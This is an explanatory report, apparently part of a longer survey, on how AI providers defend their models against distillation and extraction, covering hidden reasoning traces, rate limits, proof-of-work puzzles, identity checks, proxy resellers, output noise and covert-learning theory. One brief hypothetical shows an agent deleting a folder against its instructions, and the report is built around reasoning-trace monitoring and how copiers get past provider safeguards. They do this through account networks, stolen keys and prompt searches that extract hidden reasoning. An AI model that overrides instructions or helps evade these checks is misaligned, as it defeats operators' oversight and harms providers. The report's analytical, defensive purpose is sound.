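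These figures all concern the theft of hidden traces. The Oxford researchers' expander and Zhang and colleagues' inversion model need only the answers and summaries that the API sends to every paying customer, so cutting the success rate of extraction from 54.0% to 0.2% does not stop them. The safeguards do make the hidden trace much harder to get, and OpenAI's study suggests that this matters for students with large inference budgets.

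### What customers lose

Unlike most of the defenses in the earlier sections, this one still gives customers correct answers, but they can no longer see how the model reached them.

Losing access to the full trace matters most to people who run agents, programs in which a model takes many actions on its own. O'Shei argues that the trace is often the first sign that an agent has gone astray, and that seeing it can let an operator stop the agent before it does something destructive. For example, an agent cleaning up a server might decide to delete a folder that looks unused, despite instructions to leave it alone. The trace would show that the agent had read the instruction and decided to override it, while a summary might include only the removal of unused files. O'Shei concedes that written reasoning is not always reliable, so a harmless-looking trace does not guarantee that the agent is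 behaving well. But a trace that shows an agent ignoring its instructions is still useful, even if other traces don't reveal this.

Summarized reasoning also makes debugging harder. A developer whose program gets a wrong answer needs to know whether the model misread the question, lacked a fact or made an arithmetic error, because each calls for a different fix. A summary that misdescribes a step, as GPT-5.4 mini's did with the vectors, can mislead the developer about the cause. Customers also have to trust the provider's count of reasoning tokens because they cannot check it against the full reasoning text.

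The rules that protect encrypted reasoning also cause problems for developers, who have ordinary reasons to edit a conversation's history, such as shortening it to save money or removing an outdated document. With GPT-6.2, editing an earlier message discards the reasoning that came after it, and the customer may have to pay for the model to reason again. KultureGeek reports that some products built on Claude had to change to fit Anthropic's restrictions.

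Many customers will not mind that the full reasoning is hidden. Someone who wants a recipe or a translation has no use for a 2,500-token trace, and a good summary is easier to read. Providers could also give full traces to customers they have vetted, although each additional customer with access could leak them.

Outside researchers are harder to accommodate because those who study whether a model's stated reasoning matches its behavior need the reasoning itself, which only the provider has for these models. This also now makes it difficult to check whether hiding traces prevents distillation. Zhang and colleagues could compare rebuilt traces with real ones only for R1, because it is open. The Oxford researchers could compare them for Claude and GPT only because of a weakness that the providers have since worked to remove. To repeat OpenAI's cybersecurity study on GPT-6.2, an independent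 team would need OpenAI to supply the traces.

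## Rate limits, query budgets and prices

Even if a provider hides the reasoning trace, any customer can still buy the answers and summaries. The provider can also make its outputs slow or expensive to collect without changing them, so customers who stay within the limits get exactly the teacher model's answers.

### How long one account would take

A rate limit caps the requests or tokens an account can use per minute or per day. A quota caps the total over a longer period. Providers use both largely to ration scarce computing power, and also to discourage copying and other unwanted uses. The Hans India's *Anthropic Sets Weekly Limits on Claude AI to Curb Misuse, Maintain Reliability* describes how Anthropic put weekly caps on its subscriptions in 2025 because some customers ran its coding tool around the clock and others shared or resold their accounts. Anthropic expected the caps to affect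 fewer than 5% of users, and it let subscribers to the more expensive plans continue at API prices after reaching them.

Suppose a copier wants 100,000 reasoning traces and the provider allows 100 requests per account per day. One account would need 1,000 days, and the teacher model would be long out of date by then. A hundred accounts would need ten days, as would a single account collecting only 1,000 traces.

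### What a training set costs

If each of the 100,000 traces has 10,000 tokens, the whole set has a billion tokens and costs $20,000 at $20 per million output tokens. The same money buys less text if the provider bills for reasoning but returns only a summary. At the ratio Zhang and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 mini, the copier would get about 240 million tokens of summary, plus the answers.

$20,000 is little compared with the cost of training. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning its base model into the reasoning model R1, mostly through RL, cost $294,000 in computing time. It had earlier put the cost of the base model's final training run at about $5.6 million. Both figures leave out salaries and earlier experiments. Besides the $20,000, the copier needs a capable student model to start from and computing power to train it, and will probably want RL afterwards.

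A useful training set can also be much smaller. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, which raised its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 8 correct answers to 15. At 10,000 tokens each, 1,000 traces would cost $200. The Qwen model was already strong, and the researchers had carefully picked the questions from a much larger pool, so 1,000 random traces would probably have done less.

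More recent results also point to small budgets. Zhang and colleagues paid $173 for 10,000 answers. The Zurich researchers needed about 10,500 calls to undo mild antidistillation sampling. At 650 tokens per reply and $20 per million tokens, those calls would cost under $140. For larger models, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than recent campaigns collected, but gives no figures.

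A provider could raise its prices, but honest customers would pay them too. For 100,000 traces to cost as much as DeepSeek's $294,000, the provider would have to charge $294 per million tokens, almost 15 times as much. An honest customer's annual bill of $1 million would then rise to nearly $15 million.

### Puzzles that get harder

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defense that keeps predictions accurate but requires a customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read each one. The puzzles get harder as the account's queries reveal more about the model, so the required computation rises mainly for suspicious accounts.

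The puzzle is HashCash, which Bitcoin mining also uses. A hash function turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without running the function. The server sends a piece of text, and the client tries one ending after another until the hash of the text plus the ending starts with $k$ zeros. This takes $2^k$ tries on average, or about a million for 20 zeros. The server checks the solution with a single hash.

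To decide how hard the puzzle should be, the provider splits its training data into parts and trains a helper model on each. Dziedzic and colleagues used 50 helpers for CIFAR-10 and 250 for MNIST. The helpers vote on every query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on any particular part of the training data, so it gives little away. The cost of a query comes from the probability that random noise of size $\sigma$, added to the vote counts, would change the winner:

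$$\frac12\sum_{i\ne i^*}\mathrm{erfc}\Big(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\Big)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$, and $i^*$ is the winning class. The function erfc equals 1 at 0 and falls quickly toward 0 as its input grows. With 250 helpers and $\sigma=10$, the formula gives practically 0 for a vote of 240 to 10 and about 0.24 for a vote of 130 to 120.

The provider adds up these costs for each account and compares the total with the total expected for an ordinary user after the same number of queries. If the difference is $x$, the time needed to solve the puzzle grows as $a^x$. Dziedzic and colleagues set $a$ to 1.0075 so that an ordinary user's total time would at most double.

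The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where the teacher had 95.6% accuracy. The DataFree attack generates its own images, and MixMatch trains on labeled and unlabeled images together.

| Who is querying | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3.0 minutes | – |
| Knockoff Nets, unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
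| DataFree, generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| MixMatch, realistic photographs | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |

Ordinary users waited 23% longer here, 14% longer on MNIST and 3% longer on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The Knockoff Nets attacker waited 174 times as long. But the attacker with realistic photographs was delayed only about as much as an ordinary user and trained the best student. Dziedzic and colleagues note that such photographs may be hard to collect. Adaptive misinformation had the same weakness, since it also worked mainly against attackers with unsuitable images. Honest customers with unusual images also wait longer, although they still get correct answers.

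The 174-fold increase brings the attacker's work to only one day on one computer, which would cost $24 if a suitable machine rents for $1 an hour. The provider could demand more work, but a steeper scale would also require more work from honest customers whenever their queries drifted from the norm.

An attacker who can predict which queries will take longest may avoid most of the delay. In one test, Dziedzic and colleagues scored each query by comparing it with the most similar training images, with higher scores meaning longer delays. They gave the attacker the exact score of every available image, and the attacker sent only those with the lowest scores. On SVHN, this cut the total time from 69 hours to about 4 minutes, while the student model's accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 88.3%. On CIFAR-10, the time fell by about half and the student's accuracy fell by 17 points. Real attackers would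 have to guess the scores, so the test favors the attacker.

The defense also slows the provider's responses, because calculating the cost of each query raised the time to answer 64 CIFAR-10 images from 0.25 seconds to 1.0, and SVHN images took 2.2 seconds. For a large language model, training even 50 helper models on separate parts of the data would be far too expensive. Raising prices is simpler for a language-model provider, which already charges by the token, and it brings in revenue instead of wasting computation on puzzles.

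A more basic problem is that the puzzles' difficulty depends on the account's history. Suppose the puzzle for an attacker's first batch of queries takes one second and the time doubles with every batch. Ten batches from one account take 1,023 seconds, but one batch from each of ten accounts takes a total of only 10 seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the attacker still has to solve puzzles for every account. That is true, but the puzzles would all be easy. The researchers also suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately, whoever sends it, and leave that idea for future work.

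### Splitting the demand

Rate limits have the same problem, because a network of accounts can spread its requests thinly, as the campaigns that providers reported in 2026 show. The last column of the table gives the average number of requests per account, calculated from the providers' own counts.

| Reported by | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
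| OpenAI | 2 days in July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 2 |
| Anthropic | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |
| Anthropic | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Anthropic | Busiest day of its largest case | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |

No practical rate limit would stop the first three. Six requests a day is fewer than many people send to a chatbot in one sitting. To stop a copier with 5,380 accounts from collecting 100,000 traces in a month, the provider would have to allow fewer than one request per account per day.

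Not all of these counts measure successful copying. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's 16,000 requests were attempts to extract hidden reasoning that did not necessarily succeed, and OpenAI isn't sure that a single group sent them. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) says that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

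According to Anthropic, the 300,000 requests came from customers of another AI company, which passed them on to Claude and saved at least some of the replies. The average of 56 requests per account therefore partly reflects what those customers asked. It still shows that the traffic could be spread across thousands of accounts without heavy use of any one of them.

A limit would have affected the last case in the table, where each account sent a request roughly every 100 seconds, day and night, at the peak. A cap of 100 requests a day per account would have cut the total from nearly 3 million to about 350,000 until the copier found more accounts, which may not take long. Anthropic has described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, which could send 2 million requests a day under the same cap. Anthropic also says that a new account replaces each one it bans, and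 Just Security reports that this happened within hours.

### Making accounts harder to get

The cost of a training set therefore depends on the cost of accounts as well as tokens. If a copier wants $N$ traces of $t$ tokens within $D$ days, the total is roughly

$$N\,t\,p+c\,\frac{N}{L\,D}$$

where $p$ is the price per token, $L$ is the daily limit per account and $c$ is what it costs the copier to open an account. With 100,000 traces, a limit of 100 a day and ten days, the copier needs 100 accounts. If an account costs $5, the limit adds $500 to the $20,000 bill. To double the bill, an account would have to cost $200. A limit matters much more when accounts are hard to get, and identity checks are meant to make them so.

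OpenAI introduced an identity check for organizations in April 2025. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025), an organization had to present a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Someone who wanted 5,380 verified organizations at once would need 5,380 people's documents. Those are harder to get than 5,380 email addresses, although criminals trade in identity documents.

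A copier can also use accounts that have already passed an ID check. Anthropic says proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. A stolen key gives the copier its owner's identity, spending record and limits, and the owner gets the bill. Fake or stolen credit cards let copiers avoid paying for tokens too. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that the ID check is a "baby step" and that providers also need to watch for abnormal behavior by verified accounts. Anthropic now demands proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that don't provide it.

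Regional bans are meant to keep out whole groups of customers. OpenAI blocked its services in China in 2024, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. Anthropic does not sell commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers get around these bans by sending requests through computers in permitted countries. Most of the 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. OpenAI described similar use of third-party routers and unauthorized resellers in a letter to the US Congress, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

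The bans also create much of the resellers' business. Many people in China want Claude for ordinary work, and a copier can hide its traffic among their requests. Anthropic says services that evade its restrictions have created a secondary market in saved conversations.

### Conversations that other people paid for

A copier who buys saved conversations doesn't need to send any queries. Anthropic reports that proxy operators often save their users' conversations without consent and sell them, and that one Chinese developer trained on conversations bought from data vendors. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also describes the purchase of conversation logs from legitimate accounts, which is much harder to stop.

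Usage limits do not stop an intermediary service from selling the replies its users receive. A thousand people can each send ten requests a day, pay their bills and pass every identity check, and the service they connect through can still sell all 10,000 replies. Most of these people are ordinary customers, and they look that way to the provider.

A copier can even make money while collecting training data. According to Anthropic, another developer used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If the service charges more than it pays for access, its users cover the whole cost of the training data.

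Distillers who buy conversation logs get whatever customers asked about, including recipes and holiday plans. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillers who query a model themselves can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Buyers' lack of control might not matter if they are interested in programming, since coding assistants produce long records of real work.

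Defenses that change a model's outputs still apply to logs sold by proxy services. If an API returns only summaries of the model's reasoning, the proxy service can sell only those summaries, and the buyer gets the same paraphrased or perturbed answers that the customer received.

### Who pays for the limits

Honest customers can need as much text as a copier. An insurer that uses a model to assess 100,000 claims, at 10,000 tokens each, spends $20,000, the same as the copier in the example. Under a cap of 100 requests a day, the insurer would need 1,000 days with one account, or 10 days with 100 accounts, which would make it look like a fraudulent network. Providers therefore raise the limits for customers who spend more. A copier willing to spend $20,000 can also qualify, at least until the provider becomes suspicious.

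Identity checks and regional bans shut out small customers, such as students in unsupported countries, more reliably than companies that can pay a proxy service. Techzine reports that some organizations were not eligible for OpenAI's check, and a developer with documents from an unsupported country cannot pass it.

Providers also lose sales when they enforce limits strictly. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges in its largest case between May and July 2026. At $20 per million output tokens, those would be worth about $3 million if the average reply had 1,000 tokens and $30 million if it had 10,000. Anthropic would not have collected all of that, because the accounts used stolen cards and keys. But Clubic's French report *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* says that Anthropic gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight these campaigns.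 A trillion output tokens at $20 per million would bring in $20 million, although much of that traffic was probably input, which providers sell at a lower price. A provider short of computing power loses less, because it can sell the same capacity to other customers.

Anthropic's charge for blocked requests, which began on September 24, 2026, is aimed at copiers and makes it more expensive to keep probing for a prompt that works. In one case Anthropic describes, a copier sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's reasoning, and then used the few that succeeded in a larger campaign. At ten cents per blocked request, that search would have cost about $1,200. An honest developer whose program automatically retries wrongly blocked requests could run up a similar bill.

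## Can useful outputs be made hard to learn from?

Most of the defenses in the earlier sections either let a determined copier get much of what they wanted or hurt customers about as much as the copier. Better engineering might fix this, but it is also possible that any output useful enough to sell can be used to train a copy. Theorists have proved several relevant results, mostly for models much simpler than a chatbot.

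### Copying as a learning problem

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) points out that model extraction closely resembles active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. Labels are often expensive because people supply them, so researchers have developed methods that need as few as possible. An attacker can use these methods to extract a model by having its API supply the labels.

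The argument assumes that the attacker knows what kind of model the API uses, such as a linear classifier, but not its parameters. The attacker can send any input, including ones no customer would send, and gets back only a label. If a learning algorithm can come within an error $\varepsilon$ of the true model using $q$ queries of its own choosing, an attacker can run it against the API with the same error and number of queries.

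Choosing the inputs can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to learn a model. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every number above some threshold between 0 and 1. Finding the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand random examples, but only ten queries if each one halves the remaining interval. In one experiment with a 64-feature linear classifier, it took 900 queries to bring the distance between the true and copied weight vectors, both scaled to length 1, below 0.0001. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, that cost nine cents.

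Sanyal and colleagues summarize this work as showing that "model extraction is inevitable". Chandrasekaran and colleagues more cautiously say that a provider "might" have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction. They turn a learning algorithm into an attack, so their argument covers only models with known efficient learning algorithms. They leave deep neural networks to future work, and note that for some kinds of model, letting the attacker choose the inputs saves few or no queries.

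Some extraction attacks on neural networks reportedly needed very few queries, such as about 2,000 for a text classifier built on the language model BERT. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) attributes most of this success to data the attackers already had, and notes that active-learning researchers report less impressive results in practice. An attacker with suitable data could have got part of the way without querying the teacher.

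### What random errors cost each side

A provider might hope to prevent copying by giving some wrong answers. Suppose an API answers yes-or-no questions and flips a fraction $\eta$ of its answers at random. Count "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. Over many inputs whose true answer is "yes", the returned answers average $(1-\eta)-\eta=1-2\eta$ instead of 1. The flips weaken every pattern in the answers by the same factor. With $n$ examples, the random error in such an average shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so the student needs more examples to see a weaker pattern equally clearly. The number grows by a factor of about

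$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

The table applies this to a student that would need 10,000 undefended answers.

| Answers flipped | Wrong answers customers get | Factor | Answers the copier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1.6 | about 15,600 |
| 20% | 1 in 5 | 2.8 | about 27,800 |
| 30% | 3 in 10 | 6.25 | 62,500 |
| 40% | 2 in 5 | 25 | 250,000 |

This defense would hurt the provider much more than the copier. At the price Zhang and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4 mini's answers, flipping 30% of them would raise the copier's bill from $173 to about $1,080, but it would also make the API useless for most purposes. The student could even become more accurate than the API, because random errors largely cancel out in training.

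Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $\rho$ be the highest probability of a wrong answer on any input. If $\rho$ is below one half, the attacker can ask each question $r$ times and keep the most common answer, with

$$r=\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

Here $q$ is the number of queries the attack would need without the defense, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that some vote comes out wrong. For the 900-query attack, with 30% of answers flipped and $\delta=0.05$, $r$ is about 490, so the attack takes about 441,000 queries and costs $44. An algorithm designed for noisy answers needs far fewer queries than voting. With 40% of answers flipped, it copied the 64-feature classifier with 36,546 queries, for $3.65.

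With more than two classes, voting can find the correct class even when most answers are wrong. If a ten-class API is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong class appears only about 7% of the time.

Giving the same wrong answer each time a question is asked would defeat voting here too. The copier in the table would be no worse off, because the copier never asks the same question twice and trains the student on many different inputs. Customers would lose more, since voting would no longer help them. If 30% of answers are wrong and the errors are fresh each time, a customer who asks 15 times and takes the majority answer is right 95% of the time, compared with only 70% if the errors repeat.

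### Errors in chosen places

The calculation above assumes that errors are equally likely everywhere, but a provider can choose where to make them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defense of this kind that Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed for linear classifiers. For each query, the API answers with a slightly different classifier, drawn at random from a group centered on the true one. These classifiers all agree on inputs far from the boundary between the classes, but near the boundary the answer is close to random.

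An efficient attacker sends most queries near the model's decision boundary, because those answers reveal the most. In tests, about half the answers to these queries were wrong, so voting over several answers failed, and the best query-choosing algorithms could not recover the model. The defense's designers reported no notable loss of accuracy, probably because few ordinary inputs lie close to the boundary.

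A cruder method still worked. The attacker sends random inputs, multiplies each by its answer (+1 or −1) and adds up the results. The parts of the inputs perpendicular to the true weight vector tend to cancel out, while the parts along it build up because answers are right more often than wrong. The sum therefore points in roughly the same direction as the weight vector.

This attack needed at most about 10,000 queries, or $1, to reach an error of 0.1. That error corresponds to an angle of about 6 degrees, so the copy would disagree with the original on about 3% of inputs spread evenly in all directions. Reaching an error of 0.001 took about 10 million queries, or $1,000. The defense therefore does little to stop someone who wants a working substitute, but it makes a precise copy much more expensive than the nine cents it cost undefended. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider this kind of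 noise the most promising direction for defenders.

A provider can also make its API consistently wrong about a whole category. If the API always describes one poisonous mushroom as edible, a student model will learn the same mistake however many answers it collects, but customers will believe it too. ModelGuard avoids misleading customers in this way by hiding only the exact scores, so its guarantee does not cover the top label.

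### Useful outputs that teach nothing

Some useful outputs are nearly impossible to learn from, so there is no general law that a useful output must reveal how to produce more like it. For example, a digital-signature service signs documents with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures. Customers get a valid signature each time, yet cryptographers believe that even someone who has collected a million of them cannot sign a new document.

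Random errors can also turn an easy learning problem into a very hard one. A parity function has a secret set of positions in a string of bits, and it returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. For strings of 1,000 bits, slightly more than 1,000 random examples without errors are enough to find the set by solving linear equations. If the API flips 10% of the answers, the rule in the table suggests that about 1.6 times as many examples would be enough. A few thousand examples contain enough information, but nobody knows a practical way to extract it. Solving the equations with 1,000 of the examples works only if none of them is wrong, and the chance of that is about 1 in $10^{46}$.

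Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the belief that Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) is hard. LPN shows that the number of examples needed to learn a model is a limited measure of difficulty, because it leaves out the computing time needed to find the model. The general bounds that Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite also ignore this computing time.

Mathematics and programming are probably easier to learn from examples than signatures or noisy parities are. The teacher acquired these skills partly from examples, and the students in earlier sections improved after training on a few thousand worked solutions. A provider also can't choose to make a skill hard to learn, because customers want mathematics done in the ordinary way, with steps that follow from each other, and those steps are easy to learn from.

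### Queries that hide their purpose

Instead of altering answers, a provider can monitor each customer's queries and cut off anyone who seems to be copying the model. Attackers who choose their inputs carefully may give themselves away, since their queries can look very different from an ordinary customer's. Researchers in covert learning study whether a learner can disguise its queries. Under the definition in *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023), someone who sees every query and response should be unable to efficiently learn more about the function than they could from random examples.

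The parity function allows a simple version of the trick. Suppose the secret set contains positions 2 and 3 of a four-bit string, and the learner wants to know whether position 2 is in it. The direct query, 0100, would make that purpose obvious. The learner instead picks a random string, 1011, flips its second bit to get 1111, and sends the two strings from different accounts. The answers, 1 and 0, differ, so position 2 must be in the set. Each account has sent only one random-looking string, so a watcher who can't connect the accounts learns nothing about what the learner wanted to know.

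Holmgren and Jawale extend this idea to $k$ servers that all answer queries about the same function, and prove that any $k-1$ of them can pool their records without learning the purpose of the queries. Their method covers functions that a small number of parities can describe. The number of queries grows exponentially with $k$, so hiding from many cooperating servers quickly becomes impractical. A copier's separate accounts play a similar role to the servers, and the copier loses this protection if the provider links all of them.

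*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) removes the need for separate servers. Assuming LPN is hard, its algorithms learn parity functions and decision trees while a watcher sees every query. To extend the example, the learner could send many random strings, combine 0100 with a secret selection of them, and flip a few bits of the result. Recovering the selection is an LPN problem, so the watcher can't tell the combined string from a random one. The learner knows the selection and can subtract its effect from the answer. A flipped bit spoils an answer only if it lands on a position that the function uses, and the learner can correct for this by repeating with new strings.

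Canetti and Karchmer also consider an intermediary that changes the answers. A learner with some additional random examples from a trusted source can either learn correctly or detect the tampering and stop. One intended use is drug research, where a company might want an outside laboratory to run experiments without finding out what the company is looking for. They also note that their work exposes limits in current defenses against model extraction.

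### What a watcher can guarantee

Karchmer (2022) applies these ideas to defenses that analyze the statistics of a client's queries. Such a defense is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from reconstructing the model.

A detector of this kind can secure a model by forcing all queries to look like ordinary inputs, provided the model is hard to learn from such inputs. But Karchmer also proves, assuming a strong form of LPN hardness, that for models computable by moderate-sized decision trees, no efficient detector that meets a basic version of completeness can also be sound. The covert learner's queries look like an honest client's, so a detector that accepts the client also accepts the learner.

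Some detectors may still work in practice despite this result. It covers decision trees, not neural networks, and the disguise depends on honest queries looking like random strings. A chatbot's customers don't send random strings, so a covert learner's queries would stand out.

The condition for security is more relevant to language models, and it is discouraging for providers. Distillers use ordinary mathematics and programming questions, which teach a student model very well, so they don't need to disguise their queries cryptographically. *ActiveThief* (Pal et al., 2020) found something similar with image and text classifiers. Its attack queried the classifiers with unlabeled public data and evaded PRADA, the leading detector of extraction attacks at the time.

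Providers also know things that Karchmer's model leaves out, such as which accounts share a payment card or send requests at the same times. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, the Oxford researchers argue that defenses should consider many queries together, because one request rarely reveals its purpose. They infer from public reports that providers mostly recognize campaigns only after they have happened. A copier can make it harder to act in time by spreading the work over many accounts and locations. But a provider that could link 5,000 accounts in time could give them one shared limit, which would fix the main weakness of per-account limits.

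Monitoring many queries together could also stop attacks that altering answers does little to prevent. For example, a copier can use the teacher to grade a student's attempts for RL, which requires only a score for each attempt. A score contains no reasoning to hide or rewrite, and corrupting it would also mislead customers who use the model as a grader. The Oxford researchers add that this monitoring could catch automated searches for prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

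### Does the same meaning carry the same lesson?

The Oxford researchers argue that a defense protects little if it changes only the wording of individual responses. If the edited output has the same meaning as the full reasoning trace, they say, somebody can rebuild an approximate trace from it. As in their attack on summaries, the rebuilt trace only has to be good enough for later RL to build on. They compare such defenses to watermarks in generated text, which often disappear when someone rephrases the text.

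Removing some of the meaning would work better, but it would hurt customers too. A mathematician and someone copying the model may both ask for a proof of the same theorem, and leaving out steps makes the proof worse for both of them. The researchers also expect providers that do this to lose customers to competitors with better but less protected models. Allouah and colleagues describe the same conflict in tool use, error corrections and feedback on a customer's own work, as well as in written reasoning.

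This argument is strongest when the output itself demonstrates the skill, as a proof, program or essay does, and weaker when the customer wants only a result. The best move in a chess position takes a few characters to write, while the analysis behind it might take pages. Withholding that analysis takes nothing from a player who just wants the move, but it removes most of what someone learning chess could use. Jiang's experiment fits this distinction, since stripping out explanations hurt the student model's performance in mathematics but not in coding.

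Zhang and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek-R1 showed that rebuilding the reasoning from the result alone is also much harder than expanding a summary. A copier with a helper model strong enough to do this would need the teacher less.

Results given without the reasoning steps still have some training value. A correct answer can be used to grade a student model's attempts in RL, but RL works only if the student sometimes succeeds. Withholding the steps should therefore make it harder to learn problems far beyond the student's ability and have little effect on those it can already solve occasionally.

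### What partial protection buys

A provider that can't stop copying may still be able to keep some skills out of the copy. The Oxford researchers make an exception for refusals in particular domains. Anthropic's safeguards prevent Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, and they reportedly stopped a rival developer from distilling its cyber skills. A refusal gives the student model no answer to imitate, and customers outside that field hardly notice it.

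Refusals block security professionals who defend computer systems, and they can't cover the harmless coding answers that OpenAI warns may also teach skills useful in cyberattacks. This defense is practical only for a narrow subject that the provider can reliably recognize.

The Oxford researchers also see some value in summaries, even though their attack got around them, because a copier has to do extra work to turn a summary into training data. They describe that work as cheap, so it adds little to the cost of copying.

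Perturbing outputs can also be useful if it only delays copying. Suppose a copier collects 5,000 answers a day and needs 100,000, which takes 20 days. If the provider flips 30% of its yes-or-no answers, the copier needs 625,000 and takes 125 days. The provider could cause the same delay by limiting the copier to 800 answers a day, without giving anyone wrong answers. But the copier could get around that limit by opening more accounts, whereas with flipped answers it would still need 6.25 times as many answers.

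The value of a 105-day delay depends on what the copy is for. A commercial rival might end up with a copy of a model that the provider has already replaced. In cybersecurity, the delay could give software makers time to find and fix weaknesses with the original model before an unguarded copy is available. The delay helps less against a rival that copies continuously, because the rival gets each new model late but doesn't fall further behind.
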